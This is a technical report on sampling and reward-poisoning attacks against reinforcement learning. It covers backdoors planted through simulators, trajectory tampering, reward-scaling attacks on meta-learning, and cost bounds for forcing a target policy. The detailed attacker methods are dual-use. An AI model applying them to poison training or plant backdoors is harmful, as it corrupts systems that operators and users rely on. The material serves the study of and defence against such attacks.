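# Sampling attacks on reinforcement learning: tampering with rewards between the simulator and the learner

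## Simulators, learners and the samples that pass between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use it for robots, recommender systems, self-driving vehicles and the fine-tuning of language models. Trial and error on real machines is expensive and can be dangerous, so much of the training uses a simulator, a program that receives an action and returns the next state and, in many set-ups, a reward.

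The learner, meaning the whole training side, gets all its information about the simulated world from the samples the simulator sends. In a sampling attack, someone between the simulator and the learner alters these samples, most simply the rewards, so that the agent learns the wrong behaviour. Li, Lei and Zhu named and formalised this attack in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They argued that it requires less knowledge of the system than taking over the simulator does.

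### One training step

The learner usually has two parts: a sampler, which collects experience, and an optimiser, which uses that experience to improve the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions. At each step, the sampler reads the current state, such as a robot's position, and picks an action according to the policy. It sends the action to the simulator, which returns the next state and a reward. The sampler stores the state, action and reward together. The sequence from one complete run is called a trajectory. After a number of runs, the sampler passes the batch of trajectories to the optimiser, which adjusts the policy once, and the loop repeats.

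In one of Li and colleagues' test tasks, a point has to find a goal on a plane. A run lasts at most 100 steps and a batch holds 20 runs, so the learner receives up to 2,000 rewards before it first adjusts to that task. This batch is the optimiser's only information about the simulated world.

The link is whatever carries the samples, such as a network connection, a message queue or a function call inside one program. The reward does not always cross it. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, point out that MuJoCo and PyBullet, two physics simulators common in robotics, return only states, and that the practitioner's own code computes the reward from them. An attacker between such a simulator and that code has no reward to change and would have to falsify the states instead.

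### From rewards to a changed policy

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP:

$$M=(S,A,P,r,\gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything from the past that affects the future.

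The agent tries to maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps ahead counts for 0.86 today. The value function gives the return that an agent can expect from a state if it follows policy $\pi$, and the Q-function gives the same for a state and a particular first action:

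$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t\mid s_t=s]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a]$$

Some algorithms estimate $Q$ from samples and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and $D$ for a batch of trajectories of $H$ steps each, the sampled policy gradient is

$$\hat{\nabla}J(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau\in D}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h;\theta)\,R^h(\tau)$$

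where $R^h(\tau)$ is the total reward in trajectory $\tau$ from step $h$ to the end. The term with the logarithm is the direction in which to move $\theta$ so that the action taken at step $h$ becomes more probable. The reward total multiplies it. A large positive total pushes hard towards repeating the action, and a negative one pushes away from it. Whoever controls the rewards therefore controls the size and the sign of every push.

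A single false reward can make an agent prefer the worse action. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, as in a two-armed bandit. Action A always gives a reward of 1, and action B always gives 0.8. The agent estimates $Q$ for each action by averaging the rewards it receives. After four tries of each, the estimates should be 1 and 0.8. But if someone on the link between the simulator and the learner changes one of A's four rewards from 1 to 0, A's estimate falls to 0.75 and B looks better.

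How long the damage lasts depends on how the agent learns. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it never tries A again and the error is permanent. If it still tries A now and then, two more honest rewards put A back in front, at five sixths against 0.8. Many algorithms replace the plain average with a running update,

$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\eta\,[\,r-Q(a)\,]$$

in which the step size $\eta$ sets how far a new sample moves the estimate. With $\eta=0.25$, a false 0 again pulls A from 1 down to 0.75, but now one honest reward is enough to lift it to 0.8125.

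In a task with many states, a false reward also affects the estimates for other states. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves the estimate for each state and action towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a corridor of three states with a reward of 1 at the far end and a discount factor of 0.9. After the first run, the last state has an estimate of 1 and no other state has a positive estimate. After the second run, the state before it has an estimate of 0.9, and after the third, the first state has an estimate of 0.81. A forged reward at the end of the corridor would spread backwards in the same way, changing the estimates for states whose own rewards the attacker had not altered.

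### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker inside the simulator controls what happens in the simulated world. Rathbun and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who develops and publishes a simulator with a hidden alteration. Their attack, Daze, plants a backdoor without seeing or changing any rewards. A backdoor is a behaviour that the trained agent shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. During training, the simulator occasionally inserts the trigger into the state. If the agent then fails to take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator executes random actions for a while instead of the agent's choices. Random actions earn poor returns in almost any task worth training for, so the agent learns to take the attacker's action when the trigger appears.

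An attacker on the link between the simulator and the learner can read and rewrite messages in both directions. Security researchers call this a man-in-the-middle attack, and *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it for reinforcement learning. If the attacker replaces the outgoing action, the simulator executes the replacement and moves to whatever state follows from it. Adding an amount $\epsilon$ to the returning reward changes nothing in the simulator, and the learner receives $r+\epsilon$ with the true next state. This kind of reward tampering, which most papers call reward poisoning, leaves every state and action in the trajectory genuine.

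In *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), the attacker is on the training machine and has access to the learner's stored data. The attacker waits until a run is over, reads the finished trajectory, selects some of its samples, and alters their states and rewards before the optimiser trains on them. With some algorithms, the altered samples go into a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the optimiser draws repeatedly. This whole-trajectory tampering lets the attacker size the false rewards according to how each run turned out, whereas an attacker in the simulator normally has to tamper step by step without knowing what will follow.

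The two papers share three authors but differ on how hard it is to reach the store. The 2024 paper says that whole-trajectory tampering requires the same access as step-by-step tampering. The 2026 paper objects that whole-trajectory tampering often requires malware with direct access to the machine's memory. Both can be right, because the 2024 paper assumes an intruder who is already on the training machine, while the 2026 paper considers a developer who never needs to enter it.

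Attackers who interfere with the simulator, the link or the stored data do so during training and change the policy itself. An agent's inputs can also be attacked after deployment. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that controls a physical plant using a Q-function it has learned. Their attacker first listens in to learn how the plant behaves, then sends the agent plausible false readings while steering the plant towards failure. The interception resembles a sampling attack, but it doesn't change the trained policy, and the attacker has to remain in place to keep deceiving the agent. After a training-time attack, the damage stays in the policy even if the attacker leaves before deployment.

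Attackers in the same position can change different things. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort published attacks by whether they change states, actions, rewards or the model itself. Research on training-time attacks has focused mostly on rewards. The short review in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites seven papers on altered rewards in the single-agent case, two on altered transitions and one on altered actions. Li and colleagues chose rewards because a reward is one number, which an attacker can simply rescale, while convincing changes to states or actions may take more elaborate tools.

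### Aims, budgets and no-regret learners

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the agent to adopt a particular behaviour, the target policy. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) write the altered reward as $r_t+\delta_t$, where the attacker chooses each $\delta_t$ to drive the agent towards that policy. In one of their examples, a conversational program learns from its users' replies, treating gratitude as a positive reward and anger as a negative one. A hostile user can therefore tamper with the reward just by answering angrily, without breaking into the system. Rangi and colleagues use a strict definition of success, under which an attack succeeds only if the altered rewards give the target policy a higher value than any other policy in every state where the two differ.

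An untargeted attack aims only to make the agent perform poorly. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, the attacker knows the environment's MDP and the agent's Q-learning algorithm. When the agent's estimated Q-value exceeds a threshold, which suggests the agent is doing well, the attacker flips the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. Good actions then look harmful or less rewarding than they are. The attack of Li and colleagues is also untargeted, since their attacker looks for the change that leaves the agent with the worst possible policy.

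An attacker who could rewrite everything would win trivially, so researchers put a price on the changes. For $T$ runs of $H$ steps, with $\epsilon_{t,h}$ the amount that the attacker adds to the reward at step $h$ of run $t$, the attack cost is either the total size of the changes or their number:

$$C_{\text{size}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|\epsilon_{t,h}|$$

$$C_{\text{number}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}(\epsilon_{t,h}\neq 0)$$

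An attack budget is a limit, fixed in advance, on how much an attacker may tamper with the samples. Papers set very different limits, which makes their figures hard to compare. Li and colleagues limit the size of the change but let the attacker rescale every reward in a batch. *SleeperNets* limits the fraction of samples altered, and its attack succeeds by altering less than 0.05% of them, though the individual changes can be large. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, penalize the attacker for the size of each change and add a fixed penalty for every step at which the learner does not follow the target policy.

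The cost of an attack also depends on the learner. Regret is the reward that an algorithm forgoes because it did not follow the best policy, $\pi^*$, from the start:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^{\pi^*}(s_1)-V^{\pi_t}(s_1)\right)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy in run $t$ and $s_1$ is the state in which the run begins. A learner is no-regret if $R(T)/T$ shrinks to zero as training goes on. For good algorithms, $R(T)$ grows roughly with the square root of $T$. This property is desirable when the rewards are correct, but a no-regret learner trained on false rewards converges just as reliably on whichever policy is best under those rewards.

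Suppose the attacker reports 0.7 whenever the two-action agent picks A and leaves B's reward of 0.8 unchanged. Suppose also that the agent's regret over a million rounds, measured in the rewards it receives, is 1,000. Each pick of A adds 0.1 to the regret, so the agent picks A 10,000 times, or in 1% of the rounds. The attacker makes 10,000 changes with a total size of 3,000. If the attacker reports 0 for A instead, each pick adds 0.8, so the agent reaches the same regret after only 1,250 picks of A. The attacker then makes 1,250 changes with a total size of 1,250. Larger changes reduce both the number of changes and their total size, at least if the regret stays the same, so a cap on the size of each change handicaps the attacker.

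*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning in general form. Over $T$ runs, a no-regret learner departs from the best policy only $o(T)$ times, so the share of runs with a departure shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. If the attacker can make the target policy the best one without changing the rewards for following it, they need to change rewards only when the learner departs from it, and the average amount of tampering per run also shrinks towards zero.

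This argument applies only to learners with a regret guarantee, which the neural-network methods common in practice generally lack. Murphy notes that the basic value update converges, under suitable conditions, when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, but may diverge when a nonlinear function such as a neural network produces the estimates. An attacker therefore cannot assume that such a learner will settle on the policy that the false rewards favour, and how much tampering an attack requires has to be found by experiment.

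## Theory: reward scaling as a game between attacker and learner

Li and colleagues study an attacker who multiplies every reward in a batch by one number, δ. At δ = 1 the rewards are unchanged, at δ = 0.5 they are halved, and at δ = −1 a reward of 3 becomes a penalty of 3. In theory, this does little harm to an ordinary learner, which trains on only one task, as long as δ is positive and not too large. A learner that trains a starting policy for many tasks is more vulnerable, because the size of the rewards affects what it learns as well as how fast.

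### One multiplier for all rewards

A return is a sum of rewards, so multiplying every reward by δ multiplies every return by δ, and the value function with it:

$$V^{\pi}_{\delta}(s)=\delta\,V^{\pi}(s)$$

A positive δ does not change the ranking of policies. At δ = 0.5, two policies worth 10 and 8 become worth 5 and 4, so the first is still better.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in some tasks. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) proves that replacing each reward $r$ with $cr+b$, where $c>0$, changes the best Q-function to $cQ+b/(1-\gamma)$ and leaves the best policy the same. The proof excludes tasks in which a run can truly end. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit. If an attacker halves the penalty, the agent still does best to hurry, but if the attacker adds 2 to every reward,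 the agent earns 1 point per step and does best to stay inside. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) states the invariance for multiplication and addition together without excluding such tasks, so its statement is too general.

A positive multiplier does change the speed of learning. In the sampled policy gradient, every reward total carries the factor δ, so an update with step size α becomes

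$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\delta\,\hat{\nabla}J(\theta)$$

The learner behaves exactly as if someone had changed its step size from α to αδ. In an example made up for this report, a policy has a single parameter θ and a return of $-4(\theta-1)^2$, which is highest at θ = 1. With α = 0.1, each update multiplies the distance from 1 by $1-0.8\delta$. At δ = 1, 20% of the distance remains after each update. At δ = 0.5, 60% remains, so the learner converges more slowly. At δ = 3 the factor is −1.4, so the learner overshoots further with each update and diverges. A large enough positive δ can therefore ruin training even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

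A negative δ reverses the ranking of policies, so the best policy under the altered rewards is the worst under the true ones. In the one-parameter example, δ = −1 gives a factor of 1.8, so every update moves θ further from the goal.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward while a language model was in training. The bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which normally penalises drift from ordinary language. The model still wrote natural text but optimised it for negative sentiment, producing "maximally bad output". According to the paper, flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text. An attacker who could change the reward but not the penalty would therefore probably get gibberish, which an operator is more likely to notice than fluent text with the wrong sentiment.

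### What normalisation cancels

Many learners don't use raw reward totals. They estimate the advantage of each action, $A=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Then they normalise the advantages over a batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\tilde{A}_t=\frac{\hat{A}_t-\mu_A}{\sigma_A+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Practitioners do this because very large advantages make the updates too aggressive and very small ones make them vanish.

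If an attacker multiplies every reward by δ and the value estimates have adjusted to the new scale, the advantages and their mean scale by δ and the standard deviation scales by |δ|. Normalisation therefore cancels any positive δ, apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$ in the denominator. Advantages of 0, 0, 1 and 2 become about −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51, and so do advantages of 0, 0, 10 and 20. A negative δ flips the sign of the normalised advantages, so normalisation does not protect against a reversed goal.

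Normalisation cancels the attacker's multiplier only if it is the same for every run in a batch. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that a learner with normalised returns computes an unchanged policy gradient even if the positive multiplier differs between training epochs, since each epoch has its own mean and standard deviation. Cancellation would also fail temporarily if the learner estimated the spread slowly. The training algorithm for game-playing agents in *Muesli* (2021) divides advantages by a standard deviation taken from moving averages, so a sudden jump in δ would not be cancelled until the average caught up.

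Normalisation can even help an attacker who changes rewards one at a time. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that with only two samples, normalisation erases the size of the gap between their scores. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and +1, just as scores of 0 and 100 would. An attacker who lowers the 0.51 to 0.49, a change of only 0.02, therefore swaps the −1 and +1 and reverses each sample's contribution to the update. The paper also notes that normalisation amplifies noise when a small batch gives a poor estimate of the spread.

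In practice, multiplying rewards by a positive constant can affect even a learner that normalises. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that a suitable constant was critical to the success of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on simulated robots. It hypothesises that this is because the value estimates begin training at a fixed scale and the learner compares the rewards with them. If so, an attacker could harm such a learner by undoing a well-chosen constant. Sensitivity to scale depends on the learner's design. In *Muesli*'s tests on two Atari games, one algorithm's performance deteriorated quickly as its advantages grew, while the performance of a version that clips them hardly changed over scales from 0.001 to 1,000.

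### Learning where to start

Li and colleagues attack meta reinforcement learning, which trains a starting policy that adapts to a new task after a few updates. The approach they target goes back to *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), which treats whole tasks as training examples. For each task, the method adapts a starting point using a small amount of data, measures how well the adapted version performs on fresh data, and adjusts the starting point to improve that performance.

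Finn and colleagues' original objective for reinforcement learning assumed that adaptation follows the exact policy gradient. No one can compute that gradient in a realistic task, because it averages over every possible trajectory. Fallah, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020), in *On the Convergence Theory of Debiased Model-Agnostic Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, put the sampled gradient into the objective instead:

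$$V(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[J_i\!\left(\theta+\alpha\hat{\nabla}J_i(\theta,D)\right)\right]$$

Here $i$ is a task drawn at random, $J_i$ is the expected return in that task, and $D$ is a batch of trajectories that the starting policy collects in that task. The attack depends on this version of the objective because an attacker on the link can influence adaptation only through $D$.

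One training iteration has two stages. The learner first draws a set of $B$ tasks. In each, it runs the starting policy, collects an inner batch $D_{\text{in}}$, and takes one step to the adapted parameters

$$\theta_i=\theta+\alpha\hat{\nabla}J_i(\theta,D_{\text{in}})$$

It then runs the adapted policy in the same task, collects an outer batch $D_{\text{out}}$, and uses the results from all the tasks to improve the starting policy with a second step size β:

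$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\beta}{B}\sum_i\Big[\big(I+\alpha\hat{\nabla}^2J_i(\theta,D_{\text{in}})\big)\hat{\nabla}J_i(\theta_i,D_{\text{out}})+\hat{J}_i(\theta_i,D_{\text{out}})\sum_{\tau\in D_{\text{in}}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi(\tau;\theta)\Big]$$

The first term in the large bracket is the outer gradient, corrected using the matrix of second derivatives $\hat{\nabla}^2J_i$ because moving the starting point also moves the adapted point. The second term accounts for how the starting policy affects which trajectories appear in the inner batch. Fallah and colleagues added this term, which makes the update correct on average. Finn and colleagues' update lacks it and is slightly biased.

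*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) distinguishes gradient-based methods from memory-based ones, which don't explicitly separate adapting to a task from learning general knowledge. The survey traces the memory-based methods up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large generalist system. An analysis that treats δ as a change to the adaptation step therefore does not carry over to memory-based methods.

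### Tampering with the inner batch, the outer batch or both

If the attacker multiplies only the rewards in the inner batch, adaptation during training uses the wrong step:

$$\theta_i=\theta+\alpha\,\delta\,\hat{\nabla}J_i(\theta,D_{\text{in}})$$

The attacker does not alter the outer rewards, so the learner gets an accurate score for a policy that has adapted too little, too much or in the wrong direction. The learner then finds the starting policy that works best with a step of αδ. After training, the attacker is gone and adaptation uses the true step α, to which the starting policy is no longer well suited. A positive multiplier can therefore change the result of meta-learning, even though it cannot change the best policy in an ordinary task.

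Finn and colleagues note that their training can be seen as making a task's results highly sensitive to the parameters, so that a small step brings a large improvement. How well such a starting policy performs after the step therefore depends heavily on the step's length. If the learner normalised the advantages in each inner batch, the attack would fail, at least for positive δ, because the true and altered rewards would produce the same step.

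If the attacker instead multiplies the outer batch's rewards by δ, the only effect is to change β to βδ, because both terms in the update above are proportional to those rewards. This is equivalent to multiplying all of an ordinary learner's rewards by δ. A positive δ changes how fast the learner improves the starting policy, while a negative δ makes it search for the starting policy from which adaptation on untampered rewards leads to the worst results.

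Li and colleagues also consider an attacker who alters both batches. If the multiplier δ is the same for both, the learner adapts with a step of αδ and improves its starting policy with a step of βδ. When δ is positive, the best starting policy is the same as under the inner attack alone, and only the speed of the outer updates differs. When δ is negative, the learner steps the wrong way within each task, and its outer updates also move it toward starting policies that make the outcome as bad as possible.

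### The two-level problem and its replacement

Li and colleagues treat the attack as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower makes the best response to it. The attacker leads by choosing δ from an allowed range Δ, and the learner follows by training on the altered samples. For the inner attack, write

$$V(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[J_i\!\left(\theta+\alpha\,\delta\,\hat{\nabla}J_i(\theta,D)\right)\right]$$

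for the true return after tampered adaptation. $V(\theta,1)$ is then the return after honest adaptation, which is what the victim cares about after deployment. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;V(\theta^*(\delta),1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\max_{\theta}V(\theta,\delta)$$

The problem has two levels because the attacker cannot judge a value of δ until they know which starting policy the learner will settle on in response to it.

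The attacker wants to minimise the return of a policy that has adapted on unaltered rewards. They can't measure this return just by watching the link, because every outer batch during the attack comes from a policy that adapted on altered rewards. To measure it, they would have to run a policy adapted on unaltered rewards themselves, using their own simulator or sending extra traffic to the victim's. They would also need to know how a small change in δ shifts the learner's final starting policy, which they can't measure directly from an unfinished training run.

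Li and colleagues therefore replace the two-level problem with a minimax problem, in which both sides act on the same quantity:

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\max_{\theta}\;V(\theta,\delta)$$

The attacker now tries to lower the return after tampered adaptation, and the outer batches contain samples of exactly that. The derivative they need for one task is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\delta}J_i\!\left(\theta+\alpha\,\delta\,\hat{\nabla}J_i(\theta,D)\right)=\alpha\,\hat{\nabla}J_i(\theta,D)\cdot\nabla J_i(\theta_i)$$

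which is α times the inner product of two gradients: the one the learner follows when it adapts and the one at the point where it lands. (To compute it this way, the attacker needs the policy as well as the samples.) If the two gradients point in similar directions, a longer step would help the learner, and the attacker gains by shrinking δ. If they point in opposite directions, the learner has overshot, and the attacker gains by raising δ.

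The replacement is useful only if the return after tampered adaptation is close to the return after honest adaptation. Li and colleagues' Proposition 1 bounds the gap by a constant times the distance of δ from 1:

$$|V(\theta,\delta)-V(\theta,1)|\le C\,|1-\delta|$$

From the same starting policy and inner batch, the untampered and tampered steps end at points $\alpha|1-\delta|\,\|\hat{\nabla}J_i\|$ apart. The returns at these points therefore differ by at most that distance times the maximum slope of the return. At δ = 1 the points coincide and the difference is zero. As δ moves away from 1 in either direction, the bound grows in proportion to $|1-\delta|$, so the guarantee weakens.

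Fallah and colleagues' Lemma 1 makes it possible to put a number on $C$. They assume that no reward exceeds $R$ and that the gradient of $\log\pi$ is never longer than $G$. Then no policy gradient is longer than

$$\eta_G=\frac{GR}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and $C=\alpha\eta_G^2$ satisfies the bound. With $G=R=1$, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, this gives $C=10^7$. A run with about 100 rewards can return at most 64 in total, so the bound is uninformative unless δ lies within about six millionths of 1.

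The convergence theorem of Fallah and colleagues holds only for much smaller steps, about one millionth under comparable assumptions, which reduces $C$ to around 98. At δ = 0.967 the gap could still be as large as 3.2, and at δ = −1 the bound would exceed the largest possible return. These are worst cases, and real gaps may be far smaller. But Proposition 1 justifies the minimax problem only for mild tampering, not for reversing the sign of the reward.

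### Two tasks worked through

A small example, again invented for this text, shows how much the two problems can differ. There are two equally likely tasks and one parameter θ. The return is $-\theta^2$ in the first task and $-4(\theta-1)^2$ in the second, so the return peaks at θ = 0 in the first and at θ = 1 in the second, which is steeper. The inner step size is α = 0.1, gradients are exact, and the attacker alters only the inner batch.

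One tampered step multiplies the distance to the goal by $1-0.2\delta$ in the first task and by $1-0.8\delta$ in the second. The learner therefore looks for the θ that minimises the mean loss, meaning the mean return with its sign reversed:

$$\tfrac12\left[(1-0.2\delta)^2\,\theta^2+4(1-0.8\delta)^2\,(\theta-1)^2\right]$$

The solution is a weighted average of the two goals:

$$\theta^*(\delta)=\frac{4(1-0.8\delta)^2}{(1-0.2\delta)^2+4(1-0.8\delta)^2}$$

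With honest rewards, one step covers 80% of the distance to the goal in the steep task and only 20% in the other. The learner can rely on adaptation for the steep task, so it starts at 0.20, close to the other task's goal. The table shows this case and five with tampered rewards. The third column is the loss that enters the minimax problem, and the fourth is the victim's loss once adaptation uses honest rewards again.

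| δ | Learned start | Mean loss after tampered adaptation | Mean loss after honest adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.144 | 0.208 |
| 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 0.967 | 0.24 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.208 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 0.648 | 0.260 |

At δ = 0.967 the start moves from 0.20 to about 0.24, but the victim's loss rises by only 1%. The loss is smooth and 0.20 is the best start for honest adaptation, so the loss is flat there and a small shift barely raises it. The attacker, judging by the third column, would think the loss had risen by 22%. Li and colleagues report significant damage from small efforts in their experiments, which a smooth, two-task model like this one can't explain.

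At δ = −1, adaptation pushes the policy away from each goal, and in the steep task it increases the distance by 80%. To limit this, the learner starts at 0.90, very close to the steep task's goal. Adaptation on untampered rewards then leaves the first task far from its own goal, and the mean loss is four times what it would be without the attack. The attacker can cause most of this damage by erasing the inner rewards (δ = 0) instead of reversing them. The learner then never experiences adaptation, picks the best fixed compromise at 0.80, and ends with a loss of 0.208.

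The minimax objective is also an inaccurate measure of the harm some attacks do. At δ = 1.25, the tampered step reaches the steep task's goal from any starting point, so the learner can start at 0 and reach zero loss in both tasks. This is the worst choice by the attacker's own measure, yet it leaves the victim worse off than untampered rewards would. δ = 0 and δ = 2 produce the same starting point and the same real damage, but the minimax objective is almost three times as high for one as for the other.

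The contrast is starker when the attack is on the outer batch. Halving the outer rewards would leave the learned start at 0.20, while reversing them would make it diverge, because the loss in this example has no upper bound.

### Searching for δ during training

Li and colleagues give two schemes for finding a damaging δ while the learner trains. Both use the learner's samples and need no extra simulator runs. In the intermittent scheme, the attacker holds δ fixed until the learner has nearly settled on its best response, then adjusts δ once and waits again. In the persistent scheme, the attacker adjusts δ every time the learner updates the starting policy.

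The attacker estimates more accurately if it waits for the learner to settle. At the learner's optimum, a small shift in θ has no first-order effect on $V(\theta,\delta)$, so the derivative of $V$ with respect to δ equals the derivative of the whole minimax objective. Before the learner settles, the two can differ substantially. In the two-task example at δ = 1, the loss after tampered adaptation rises at a rate of 0.416 per unit of reduction in δ if the learner has reached θ = 0.20, but the attacker measures a rate of 0.128 if the learner is still at θ = 0.80.

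The intermittent attacker has to follow the training closely enough to tell when the learner has settled, and makes slow progress while waiting. The persistent attacker doesn't have to make that judgement, but must process every batch and act on rougher estimates. A defender who compared reward statistics from one batch to the next would see long steady stretches with occasional jumps under the intermittent scheme, and a continual small drift under the persistent one. Making fewer changes gives the defender fewer chances to notice the attack, although a single large jump may be easier to spot than many small ones.

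For both schemes, Li and colleagues prove that the attacker reaches an ε-first-order stationary point within order $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations. At such a point, the gradient of the objective is no larger than ε, so small changes bring almost no further gain. Making ε ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many iterations. Fallah and colleagues obtained the same order for meta-training without an attacker, provided that each iteration uses enough samples. With small batches, their iteration count rises to order $\epsilon^{-4}$.

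The proofs need conditions on the learner's side of the game. One is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires a constant μ > 0 such that

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_\theta V(\theta,\delta)\|^2\ge\mu\left[\max_{\theta'}V(\theta',\delta)-V(\theta,\delta)\right]$$

In words, the further the learner is from its best result, the steeper the slope must be, so the learner can't get stuck anywhere below the top. The other condition, the restricted secant inequality, requires the gradient to point sufficiently towards the nearest best solution $\theta^*$:

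$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta,\delta)\cdot(\theta^*-\theta)\ge\mu\|\theta^*-\theta\|^2$$

The two-task example satisfies both conditions for every δ, with μ = 0.55, but neural-network policies are not guaranteed to satisfy them. Fallah and colleagues assumed neither condition, so they could prove only that training on untampered rewards reaches a stationary point, which might not be the best one. The analysis of the attack assumes both conditions, so its rate may not hold for the learners that people actually train.

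Even when the conditions hold, the result is local. In the example, an attacker who starts at δ = 1 and follows the gradient keeps lowering δ until it reaches the edge of the allowed range. An attacker who starts at δ = 1.3 raises it instead and stops at δ = 2, a stationary point with a minimax loss of 0.144, although δ = −1 would have given 0.648. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any minimum harm. The gradient is zero at δ = 1.25 too, so an attacker who started there would stay, even though the learner would score perfectly on the attacker's own measure.

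## Theory: which policies reward tampering can force, and at what cost

An attacker who multiplies all rewards by one number has little control over which policy the learner adopts. To force a target policy, the attacker has to change rewards selectively. The method that needs the least tampering is usually to leave the rewards for following the target policy unchanged and lower the rewards for all other actions. Whether this works depends on how large the false rewards can be and on what the learner can infer from the unaltered rewards.

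### Paying only for departures

In the earlier two-action example, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.8. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to choose B. The attacker can subtract 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent picks A, which lowers A's observed reward to 0.5, or add 0.5 whenever it picks B, which raises B's to 1.3. Either way, B's observed reward is 0.3 higher than A's, so a no-regret learner settles on B.

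Suppose that in 10,000 rounds the learner still tries A about 100 times. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward each time it does changes the rewards by a total of 100 × 0.5 = 50. Adding 0.5 to the reward whenever the learner does what the attacker wants changes them by 9,900 × 0.5 = 4,950, because the learner does so in all the other rounds. The difference widens as training goes on. If the number of times the learner tries A grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it tries A about 1,000 times in a million rounds, and the totals become 500 and 499,500.

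As before, the learner's regret caps the number of departures: if each looks at least $\epsilon$ worse under the false rewards than following the target policy, there can be at most $R(T)/\epsilon$ of them. If no single change is larger than $c$, the total cost satisfies

$$C_{\text{size}}\le c\,\frac{R(T)}{\epsilon}$$

For a learner whose regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, the total amount of tampering therefore grows with $\sqrt{T}$ too. The argument does not apply to a learner that explores at a fixed rate. An agent that picks at random in 10% of rounds tries A in about 5% of them for as long as training lasts, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time.

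In a task with several steps, lowering the immediate reward may not be enough, because a departure can lead to a better state. Rangi and colleagues show how an attacker who knows the task can allow for this. Write $\pi^\dagger$ for the target policy, and $\tilde Q$ and $\tilde V$ for values under the false rewards. When the learner takes some other action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the attacker reports

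$$\tilde r_h(s,a)=\tilde Q_h^{\pi^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))-\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde V_{h+1}^{\pi^\dagger}(s')\mid s,a\big]-\epsilon$$

When the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker reports a reward equal to the value of following the target policy from the current state, minus the value of the state the departure leads to, minus a margin. If following the target is worth 3, the departure leads to a state worth 5 and the margin is 0.1, the attacker reports −2.1. The departure then looks worth 2.9 in total.

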